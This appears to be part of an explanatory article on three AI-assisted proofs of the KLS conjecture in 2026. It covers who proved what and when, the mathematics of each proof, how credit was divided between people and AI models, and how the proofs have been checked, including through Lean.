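Diez (2026), in *Convexity, the Spectrum of Free Laplacians and Geometric Consequences*, describes Song and Zhang's proof of the constant bound as alternating between polynomial variance estimates and spectral-gap bounds that depend on curvature. This is compatible with Klartag and Lehec's account, since a better spectral gap can help control polynomials of the next degree. But version 1 already combined the same two kinds of estimate, so the alternation by itself doesn't explain the improvement.

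An alternating proof must also keep the total loss bounded. One way is to make the loss smaller in each round. If successive rounds lose factors of $1+\frac12$, $1+\frac14$, $1+\frac18$ and so on, the product stays below 2.4 however many rounds there are. Another way is to bound the polynomials of all degrees first and then apply the criterion once. Whether version 2 uses either method is unconfirmed.

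### Who was first?

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October, 10:43 | Song and Zhang submit version 1 |
| 4 October, 19:30 | Bizeul and colleagues submit a proof of the constant bound |
| 4 October, 21:21 | Song and Zhang submit version 2 |
| Later in October | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan publish a third proof |
| 21 October | Microsoft Research publishes Zhang's post |

By submission time, Bizeul and colleagues were the first to prove the constant bound, by 1 hour and 51 minutes. Their proof depends on the criterion, which Song and Zhang were the first to submit, by more than three days.

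Bizeul and colleagues cite version 1 under its original title, call their own contribution "the final step" and say that their theorem removes the remaining dependence on the dimension. Their proof therefore builds on Song and Zhang's work, although they completed it without the published version 2.

Song and Zhang don't mention Bizeul and colleagues in the abstract, and what version 2 says about that team is unconfirmed. Two people could hardly have written a 140-page paper in response to one submitted less than two hours earlier. But the submission times don't rule out that either team may have heard privately about the other's progress.

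Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan learned of version 1 while finishing their manuscript, and they describe the other two proofs of the constant bound as concurrent with theirs. In a footnote, they add that an earlier argument of theirs gave a bound on $\psi_n$ that grew like the fourth root of the iterated logarithm, which is about 1.3 for $n$ equal to one million, again ignoring constants. So a second team also had a bound involving $\log^* n$ before reaching a constant, by what they describe as a different argument. They give no date for the earlier bound, so it doesn't affect the order of publication.

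Later descriptions mostly share the credit. Diez credits Song and Zhang as well as Bizeul and colleagues. In November, Klartag and Lehec called the three proofs "contemporaneous", although both had co-written the earliest paper and so had a reason to claim priority. The opening of the Microsoft Research post doesn't distinguish the two versions or mention the other two teams.

### What can the dates show about speed?

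Song and Zhang probably did not have a complete proof of the constant bound on 1 October, because authors who can prove a famous conjecture have little reason to announce a weaker result in their title. But they may have had a draft they did not yet trust, and published version 1 to establish that the criterion was theirs.

The three and a half days between the versions therefore don't measure how fast the agents worked. An agent may have found the missing estimate overnight on 3 October, or one of the authors may have found it in September and spent those days checking it. When the project started is unknown, and it is unconfirmed whether Song and Zhang used AI at all between the versions.

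Unless Bizeul and colleagues had seen a draft, they learned of the criterion after 10:43 on 1 October and submitted a complete proof that used it within three days and nine hours. They would have had at most that long to understand the criterion, connect it to their estimates and write the paper. They could have spent longer on the cumulant bounds, which don't depend on the criterion and which they could have started after the third-moment result in July.

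## How did other teams use AI to prove the same theorem?

Two other teams used AI to prove the KLS conjecture in October 2026. In their paper, Pierre Bizeul, Boaz Klartag and Joseph Lehec credit ChatGPT with most of their proofs and ideas. Krishnakumar Balasubramanian and Shiva Kasiviswanathan say in theirs that they proposed three central ideas themselves and that several AI models helped turn them into a proof.

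### From third moments to all cumulants

Bizeul and colleagues took the criterion from version 1 of Song and Zhang's paper. They still needed a single number $R$ that bounds the Taylor coefficients of tilt averages in every dimension, and they got it from cumulants. Let $\kappa_m$ again be the size of the $m$-th cumulant with one index fixed in the worst direction. They prove that

$$\kappa_m^2 \le K^{m-1}\,\big((m-1)!\big)^2 \qquad\text{for every } m \ge 2,$$

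with the same $K$ for all isotropic log-concave measures. The factorial is unavoidable, as the exponential example showed.

For $m = 2$ the bound follows directly from isotropy, and for $m = 3$ it follows from the July result $\kappa_3^2 \le 8$. An induction based on stochastic localization proves it for higher orders. Bizeul and colleagues use Eldan's original version of the process, in which the observer learns about each direction at a rate adjusted to the remaining uncertainty. On average, the covariance then shrinks by the same factor in every direction, so $\mathbb{E}A_t = e^{-t}I$.

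Fix a direction $u$, and let $\mathcal{E}_m(t)$ be the squared size of the $m$-th cumulant of $\mu_t$ with one index in that direction and the others measured relative to the current spread. The random part of the change in the $m$-th cumulant involves the cumulant of order $m+1$. Squaring a randomly moving quantity adds a positive term to its average growth, so $\mathcal{E}_{m+1}$ appears in the growth rate of $\mathcal{E}_m$. Adding up over all time gives

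$$\mathcal{E}_m(0) + \frac12\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}_{m+1}(t)\,dt \;\le\; Cm^2\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}_m(t)\,dt + (\text{products of lower cumulants}).$$

The theorem has to bound the term $\mathcal{E}_m(0)$. The integral of $\mathcal{E}_{m+1}$ reappears on the right in the next round, as its input. For $m = 3$, the July result gives $\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{E}_3(t) \le 8e^{-t}$, whose integral is 8. There are no products at this order, and the factor $Cm^2$ can be 68, so the left side is at most 544. The integral of $\mathcal{E}_4$ is therefore at most 1,088, which is the bound needed to start the round for $m = 4$.

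The products don't break the induction, because the factorials offset the rapid growth in the number of ways to divide $m$ indices between two lower cumulants. For $m = 6$, one type of division occurs in 10 ways, and each product has a factor of $2!\cdot 3! = 12$. Multiplying these gives $120 = 5!$, the factorial already in the bound for $m = 6$. The same happens for every type of division, and there are only $m-3$ types. The induction works with $K = 144$.

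This proof depends only on the average covariance, so the localization process can run forever. Earlier localization proofs had to keep the largest eigenvalue of the covariance bounded.

### Suspension

The cumulant bound immediately covers linear functions, because the Taylor coefficient of degree $d$ of $\langle v, x\rangle$ is the cumulant of order $d+1$, with one index fixed in the direction $v$, divided by $d!$. But the criterion requires a bound for every function $f$. Suspension reduces the general case to the linear one by making the value of $f$ a coordinate of a larger measure.

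Simply attaching $f(X)$ to $X$ doesn't work, because the pair lies on the graph of $f$. If $f(x) = x^2$, the graph is a parabola, and the midpoint of two points on it is not on the parabola. The pair is therefore not log-concave, and the cumulant bound doesn't apply. Bizeul and colleagues instead take $N$ independent copies $X_1, \dots, X_N$ of $X$ and form

$$S = \frac1\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N f(X_i) + \eta\right).$$

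Here $\eta$ is a small independent noise term with density proportional to $e^{-\beta|s|}$, and $\sigma$ makes the variance of $S$ equal to one. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ flattens the graph. For large enough $N$, the curvature of the potential $V$ outweighs the graph's remaining bend, and $(S, X_1, \dots, X_N)$ has a log-concave distribution. The distribution is also isotropic if $f$ has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with the coordinates of $X$.

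The cumulant of $S$ with $d$ coordinates from one copy is $d!/(\sigma\sqrt N)$ times an entry of $\mathcal{T}_d f$. If the coordinates come from different copies, the cumulant is zero. Squaring produces a factor of $1/N$, but there are $N$ copies, so $N$ cancels:

$$\frac{(d!)^2}{\sigma^2}\,|\mathcal{T}_d f|^2 \le K^d (d!)^2.$$

The factorials also cancel. As $\beta$ grows, the noise disappears and $\sigma$ tends to one, which leaves $|\mathcal{T}_d f| \le K^{d/2}$. A function with a linear part needs an extra factor of $\sqrt2$, so the criterion applies with $R = \sqrt{2K}$, or about 17 for $K = 144$.

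One example of the construction uses the standard Gaussian in one dimension, with $f = (x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 10$. Then 200 copies are enough, and the larger measure has 201 dimensions. The cumulant of $S$ with two coordinates from the same copy is about 0.099, and the squares of these cumulants over all 200 copies add up to 1.96, well below the July limit of 8. For a general $f$ uncorrelated with the coordinates, that limit gives $|\mathcal{T}_2 f| \le \sqrt2$.

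The number of copies must grow without limit as the noise shrinks, and each copy adds $n$ dimensions. If the cumulant bound grew with the dimension, even very slowly, the argument would fail.

Bizeul and colleagues say that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in the paper. A notable exception, they say, is suspension, which they suggested themselves. They describe their role as mostly understanding the proofs and improving the exposition. This implies ChatGPT found the cumulant induction, although they don't list its contributions one by one. Suspension takes up much less of the paper than the induction, but without it the cumulant bound would cover only linear functions.

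### Maximizing over the measure and the function together

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that $C_P(\mu) \le 25$ without using the criterion or stochastic localization. Both are at Amazon, and Balasubramanian is also at the University of California, Davis. They state that the work is unrelated to their positions at Amazon.

They treat the Poincaré inequality as a question about integration. Subtract from $f$ its mean and the linear function whose gradient is the average gradient of $f$. What remains is a function whose gradient averages to zero. Let $J_0$ be the operator that recovers this function from its gradient, and let $\|J_0\|^2$ be the largest factor by which it can increase the mean square. Then

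$$C_P(\mu) \le 1 + \|J_0\|^2.$$

For the one-dimensional Gaussian, the worst case is $x^2-1$, which has variance 2 and mean squared gradient 4. So $\|J_0\|^2 = 1/2$, and the formula gives 1.5, while the true value of $C_P$ is 1. The exponential distribution has $C_P = 4$, so $\|J_0\|^2$ must be at least 3. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that 24 is enough for every isotropic log-concave measure.

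To do this, they define similar integration operators for vectors, matrices and higher-order tensors, and combine them into one operator $J$. Repeatedly integrating a constant produces the Appell polynomials, whose sizes also appear in the Song–Zhang criterion.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound these sizes by induction on the degree. Given the bounds up to degree $k$, they divide the squared coefficient of degree $k+1$ by a decreasing function of the squared coefficient of degree $k$. They then choose the measure $\mu$ and the function $f$ that maximize this quotient. Such a pair exists in each fixed dimension.

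At a maximum, small changes can't increase the quotient. Changing $\mu$ slightly therefore gives an inequality, which contains cumulants of orders $k+1$ and $k+2$. The induction does not yet provide a bound for the higher cumulant. But changing $f$ in a suitable linear direction gives an equation that contains both cumulant terms in the same proportions. This equation determines their weighted sum, so neither needs a separate estimate. Maximizing over $\mu$ alone would not have given this equation.

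The induction begins with Letwin's July inequality and gives

$$c_d^2 \le 30.25 \times 22.3^{\,d-3} \qquad\text{for } d \ge 3,$$

where $c_d$ is the largest coefficient of degree $d$. At $d = 3$ this allows coefficients up to 5.5. The exponential distribution reaches 2.45.

These bounds cover polynomials that come from constants, but $J$ also acts on many other fields. To compare those fields with the polynomials, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use a weighted form of divergence, which reverses the role of the gradient. In more than one dimension, the result may contain curl, a rotating part that no gradient can have. They separate it with a Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, which splits a field into a gradient and an orthogonal remainder. When they compute the curl, the derivatives of the original field cancel, so the curvature of $V$ is enough to control the remainder. The estimate is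 equally strong for tensors of every order.

The last step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that $\|J\|^2 > 24$, and apply the adjoint of $J$ repeatedly to a suitable field. Let $r_m$ be the factor by which the squared size changes at step $m$. If $V$ has curvature at least $a > 0$, then

$$r_{m+1} \ge r_m + a r_m^2 - \varepsilon_m,$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ comes from the constant part of the field. The Appell bounds allow that part to grow by a factor of at most 22.3 per step, while the whole field grows faster, so $\varepsilon_m$ tends to zero. The ratios $r_m$ then keep increasing by at least a fixed amount. That is impossible, because no ratio can exceed $\|J\|^2$, which is at most $1/a$. If $a = 0.01$ and the ratios stay above 23, for example, they eventually rise by at least 2.6 per step and pass the limit of 100 within about 30 further steps. The contradiction holds for every positive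 $a$, so the final bound doesn't depend on it.

In their statement on AI use, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe substantial exchanges with several unnamed models and single out three of them:

- They proposed the joint maximization. AI helped combine the two kinds of variation, construct the decreasing functions in the quotient, and prove the bounds on the coefficients.
- They proposed splitting the weighted divergence, an idea that came from earlier work by Balasubramanian. AI helped develop the curvature estimate that is independent of tensor order.
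- They proposed organizing repeated integration around recursive coefficient estimates, again drawing on an earlier paper. AI proposed using the norms of Appell coefficients and helped connect them to repeated integration.

### Who did what in the three projects?

The two statements differ in detail, and in both, people are describing their own contributions. The table compares the statements with what is known about Song and Zhang.

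| Task | Song and Zhang | Bizeul and colleagues | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing the plan | Agents reportedly proposed ideas; the source of the plan is unconfirmed | ChatGPT for most ideas; the authors for suspension | The authors, for the three ideas they list |
| Finding the key lemma | Unconfirmed for the criterion | By implication, ChatGPT for the cumulant bound; the criterion came from Song and Zhang | AI for the use of Appell norms; AI and the authors for the main estimates |
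| Writing the proofs | Unconfirmed | ChatGPT found most; the authors improved the exposition | AI helped; the shares are unclear |
| Checking | Agents reportedly checked intermediate reasoning; the authors' share is unconfirmed | The authors worked to understand the proofs | The authors say they verified every argument |

Even the itemized statement leaves the AI's share of the estimates unclear, because "helped" can mean anything from correcting a sign to writing a whole proof. "Most" is also hard to interpret, because it refers to the number of ideas, not their importance. It would be accurate even if ChatGPT had found nine routine lemmas and the authors one essential construction, though that seems unlikely here, since the cumulant induction is a substantial result and the authors don't list it as an exception.

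Bizeul and colleagues' account is more credible because they had little to gain by understating their own part. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell how much their questions guided the model. Klartag had written several of the papers the proof depends on, and an expert can reveal much of the answer by choosing what to ask.

The two teams divided the work with AI in nearly opposite ways. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mostly supplied the strategies and used AI to develop them, while ChatGPT supplied most of the ideas for Bizeul and colleagues, who then made the proofs understandable. Evidently, the theorem could be proved by working with AI in different ways, so neither team's account can fill the gaps in Song and Zhang's account.

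### Had earlier results made the problem ripe?

Bizeul and colleagues open their paper by saying that, given recent decades of progress on convex bodies, the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools". On this view, mathematicians had already done most of the work before AI completed the proof.

The proofs support part of this. Both teams need the July inequality for quadratic forms to start their inductions. Both also use exponential tilts, which Klartag had brought into the field. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan say that three papers from the summer, by Chen and Klartag, Bizeul, and Letwin, inspired their project. Diez, a mathematician at the Technion who proved an analogue of KLS for non-commuting variables in October, also says the recent proofs build on advances in the slicing and thin-shell problems.

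But AI had contributed to those advances. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the initial proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality that the July results grew out of, so AI was partly responsible if that inequality made KLS ready to be proved.

The July results weren't sufficient either, since their best bound still grew with the dimension. A complete proof needed control of every higher degree and a way to pass from that control to all functions. The authors say AI found much of what was missing, namely the cumulant induction in one paper and the use of Appell norms in the other. People suggested suspension and the joint maximization. The origin of the criterion is unconfirmed. This is the largest gap in the argument for crediting the agents, because Bizeul and colleagues call the criterion the crucial step.

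Bizeul and colleagues wrote of "little challenge" after Song and Zhang had published the criterion, so ChatGPT already had the crucial step when it worked on the final one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, who say they learned of Song and Zhang's paper only while finishing their own, describe a longer collaboration with repeated human suggestions. Even the unconditional case took Mikulincer and Zadik weeks of exchanges with AI models and further weeks of checking. These accounts don't suggest that a model could prove the conjecture given only its statement.

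The unconditional case is also evidence that the July results don't explain everything, because the bound on third moments didn't help there and a model proposed the successful approach unprompted.

Bizeul proposed an analogue of KLS for the log-Sobolev inequality, a stronger relative of the Poincaré inequality. The question is whether a log-concave measure has a good log-Sobolev constant, independent of dimension, whenever all its linear functions have Gaussian-type tails. According to the survey *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026), Bizeul's bound lost a factor of $\sqrt d$ in dimension $d$, and a release by OpenAI in October contains a bound with no such loss. After Bizeul's bound, the problem was about where KLS was in 2016, when Lee and Vempala bounded the Poincaré constant by a multiple of $\sqrt n$. AI therefore also succeeded on a problem where people had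 not already reduced the gap to a small power of a logarithm, though the KLS methods may have made this problem easier.

### What do several proofs within weeks support?

At most two of the three proofs of KLS were found independently, because Bizeul and colleagues built on the criterion. Even two are much more likely to have a common cause than to have appeared together by coincidence. If nothing had changed and independent proofs arrived at random, on average once every 31 years, the chance of another within a month of the first would be about 0.3%.

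The two obvious explanations for the cluster of proofs are the July inequalities and the improvement in AI models. Both reached mathematicians at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the cluster which mattered more. One could test this by asking an October model for a proof using only the literature up to 2023, or by giving a much older model the July papers. No result of either experiment is known. We also don't know how many teams tried the same combination and failed, which matters for judging how easy the problem had become.

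The problem was probably within reach of experts working with the AI of autumn 2026. Earlier results gave the proofs their starting point, and the models supplied some of the missing ideas. Both teams still had to find an argument that was not in the literature, so the remaining work was more than routine. One team controlled the higher-degree terms with a random process, and the other used a maximization.

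Credit also depends on how much mathematicians value explanation. In the week these proofs appeared, OpenAI released 377 proofs in many fields, and Konstantin Kakaes collected reactions for Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper on tilings but thought it was needlessly hard to read. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI and described the release as "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

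These comments concern OpenAI's release, not the KLS papers, but they show why understanding and explaining a proof can be a larger contribution than Bizeul and colleagues' modest description suggests. Their paper presents the criterion and the rest of the proof in a form that other specialists can follow. Someone who most values the discovery of ideas would give ChatGPT much of the credit for that paper, while someone who thinks a proof matters mainly because people can learn from it would give the three authors more.

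## Who has checked the proof, and how?

The KLS conjecture is now a theorem. Mathematicians have proved the constant bound in different ways, and specialists have written out a full proof of Song and Zhang's criterion in a paper of their own. The rest of version 2 has less outside support, because there is no known published account that works through it.

Agents reportedly checked intermediate reasoning during the work, and other mathematicians have been able to read the finished proof since October. A proof checker such as Lean could verify every inference, but there is no known Lean proof of KLS as of early December 2026.

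### What specialists have reworked

In version 1, the criterion is Theorem 5.1 and the bound with the iterated logarithm is Theorem 7.1. Bizeul and colleagues prove only the consequence of Theorem 5.1 that they need, following Song and Zhang's argument but supplying every lemma themselves. They don't need Theorem 7.1, because their cumulant bound replaces it. Their check therefore covers the step they call crucial, but not the estimates that Song and Zhang combined with it.

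It is a strong check of that step. Their own proof would also fail if the criterion were false, so they had good reason to look for gaps. Their role was to understand and rewrite the proofs, which is close to what a careful referee does.

At least two of the three have also looked at version 2. In their November note, Klartag and Lehec cite it by version number and attribute to it a form of the cumulant bound that all three proofs share. They had co-written one of the other proofs, so they had a motive to report any gap they knew of, but they write that three works resolved the conjecture. They also don't accept new results automatically, since in the same note they decline to assess an OpenAI preprint on a sharper form of the slicing inequality. However, they could have learned how the proof is organised without checking each line, and how closely they read the 140 pages is unconfirmed.

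### What the other proofs confirm

The table shows where the three proofs overlap.

| Ingredient | Song and Zhang | Bizeul and colleagues | Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song–Zhang criterion | Proved | Proved again and used | Not used |
| Stochastic localization | Used in version 1; unconfirmed for version 2 | Used | Not used |
| July inequality for quadratic forms | Unconfirmed | Used | Used |
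| Control of higher degrees | Their own estimates | Cumulant induction | Joint maximization |

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof would establish the theorem even if the criterion had a gap. The other two proofs show that version 2 reaches a correct conclusion, but not that each of its steps is sound. A gap in version 2 would matter to anyone who wants to reuse its estimates or judge how reliable the agents were.

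Both of the other proofs use the July inequality for quadratic forms, so a mistake in it would undermine both. Letwin and Bizeul each wrote out a derivation, but both built on Chen and Klartag's argument, which began as a proof by GPT-5.6 Pro. Several specialists have now worked with this material. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan adapt the argument to prove a related third-moment estimate and give the full proof. They thank Yuansi Chen for comments on an earlier version, but it is unconfirmed how much of it those comments covered.

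A further check of their proof came in November, when Li and Zadik (2026), in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*, recast a slight variant of it as a problem about guessing. As in stochastic localization, an observer sees a random point $X$ from a log-concave measure $\mu$ only through a noisy signal, here

$$Y_t = \sqrt t\,X + G,$$

where $G$ is standard Gaussian noise. The observer tries to guess $f(X)$. Without the signal, the best guess is the mean of $f$, and its mean squared error is the variance of $f$. Li and Zadik's equivalence says that $\mu$ has Poincaré constant at most $C$ exactly when, for every $f$ and every $t > 0$, even the best guess has

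$$\text{mean squared error} \ge \frac{\operatorname{Var} f}{1+Ct}.$$

For the standard Gaussian and $f(x) = x$, the error is exactly $1/(1+t)$, which matches $C = 1$. With the KLS bound $C = 25$ and $t = 1/25$, at least half of every function's variance remains in any dimension.

KLS follows if there is one signal strength $t$ at which a fixed share of the variance remains for every yes-or-no question about $X$. Li and Zadik show this by limiting the observer to polynomial guesses of degree at most $D$ and proving a lower bound on the error that does not get worse as $D$ grows. They explain that a standard method based on cumulants is too weak for this, so they use a more flexible one. Its main ingredient comes from a small change to the step in which Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan pass from cumulants to the Poincaré constant. Li and Zadik then combine the result with the cumulant estimates.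 Their work therefore mainly supports the second half of that proof and provides little evidence about the pages of version 2.

### How later papers use the theorem

By November, other papers were citing the KLS proofs, but few are known to depend on them. Keith Ball and Van Hoang Nguyen had shown that KLS implies Bourgain's slicing theorem, so the new result gives one more proof of slicing. In their note, Klartag and Lehec instead start from the July bound on third moments and show that the isotropic constant of every convex body is at most $\sqrt{5/\pi}$, about 1.26. For a body in isotropic position, this constant is the volume raised to the power $-1/n$, and for the cube it is about 0.29. They cite all three KLS proofs, but an error in any of them would not affect this bound.

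Diez's analogue of KLS for non-commuting variables belongs to free probability, a theory that also describes large random matrices. Diez cites two of the classical proofs, one by Song and Zhang and one by Bizeul and colleagues, but presents the free bound as a separate theorem, under a convexity condition adapted to free probability. The free result doesn't test the classical proofs, though it makes the classical statement look less isolated.

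Li and Zadik also work on Bizeul's log-Sobolev analogue of KLS. Their best bound grows like the fourth root of the dimension. Its proof needs a bound on the KLS constant, but they use Chen's older one, so this result doesn't depend on the new theorem either.

*Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity* (2026) lists Song and Zhang's paper in its references, under the title of version 2. It studies a random walk that picks a random direction and jumps to a random point along the line in that direction. Whether its results rely on the KLS theorem is unconfirmed.

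The survey *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* is more cautious than Klartag and Lehec. It calls all three preprints "claimed resolutions" of the conjecture, but names no gap in any of them.

On 22 October, Song and Zhang's paper had two versions, with no correction and no journal reference. No later version, journal submission or seminar talk has been confirmed. The lack of a journal reference means little, since refereeing a paper of this length can easily take a year. Zhang wrote Microsoft Research's post, so it doesn't count as an outside check.

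### Why checks by agents are not enough

OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October shows that errors can survive in AI-written proofs. Within three days, the company had withdrawn three of the papers, all in algebraic geometry, because of a misplaced minus sign, Quanta Magazine reported. None of the three came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena Project blog.

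How much damage a wrong sign does depends on where it occurs, and the KLS argument has examples of both extremes. The proof of the criterion in one dimension uses Bochner's identity,

$$\mathbb{E}(Lu)^2 = \mathbb{E}(u'')^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[V''(u')^2\big].$$

A minus sign before the last term would ruin the proof, because the argument needs that term to be non-negative. A quick test exposes the mistake: for the standard Gaussian and $u = x$, the correct identity reads $1 = 0 + 1$, while the wrong one reads $1 = -1$. The same proof also uses

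$$F_{-Lu}(z) = z\,F_{u'}(z).$$

A wrong sign here would not affect the conclusion, because the proof later uses only the squares of the Taylor coefficients. The error is a single character in both places, so a checker has to follow the sign through the rest of the argument to tell which one matters.

A language model checking a proof may accept a line because it resembles a familiar formula, especially if a similar model wrote the line. It is unconfirmed whether the agents that checked steps in the Song–Zhang proof ran on a different model from those that proposed ideas, so outsiders can't judge how independent the checks were.

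Vague writing can also hide missing steps. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton University, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several of OpenAI's papers in that field were too loosely written to count as proofs, though he could not point to a specific flaw in them. An agent told to list errors might find none in such a paper and pass it. Someone who tries to write out the whole argument soon discovers which steps are missing, so the new proof of the criterion by Bizeul and colleagues is worth more than a report that a reader found no mistakes.

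Few people have time for this kind of checking. One algebraic topologist wrote of the OpenAI papers, "We simply don't have the resources to correct the record." The KLS proof has received more scrutiny because it concerns a single famous theorem that several experts were already working on.

This human checking also involved AI. Li and Zadik say they used AI models to help explain the existing KLS proofs, and they list six models from OpenAI and Anthropic that they used in their project. An error in a model's explanation can mislead the person relying on it. The risk is smaller when that person then has to make the argument work in a new form, as Li and Zadik did.

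### What a Lean proof would add

Lean would catch a misplaced minus sign wherever it affected an inference. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The Xena Project gives an example of two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n \ge 3$. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample and the formal statement is false.

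A formal version of KLS has a similar trap. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets the integral of a function to zero when the true integral is infinite. Take the standard Gaussian in one dimension and

$$f(x) = \sin\big(e^{x^2}\big).$$

This function has positive variance, which is finite because the function stays between $-1$ and $1$. Its slope grows so fast that the mean squared gradient is infinite. On paper, the Poincaré inequality holds trivially because the right side is infinite, but in Lean the right side becomes zero and the inequality fails. A formal statement that covered every smooth function, without requiring a finite mean squared gradient, would therefore be false.

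Errors of this kind show up as soon as someone attempts the proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof still compiles. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38 (13%) for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it stated their main theorems.

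For comparison, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November has passed a formal check. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report, the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the proof one day after its release. They compared its statement with a definition that was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the definition to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same output file, which runs to about 17 million lines. Nobody understood the proof when the communities endorsed it. Specialists do understand how the KLS theorem follows, but its proof has not been checked by computer.

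Anyone who wants to formalize KLS can choose among the proofs. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof avoids random processes, which would save some work, but it still needs the July inequality and the gradient-map theory behind it. A Lean proof based on it would settle any remaining doubt about the theorem. It would not verify any of the 140 pages that Song and Zhang wrote with their agents.
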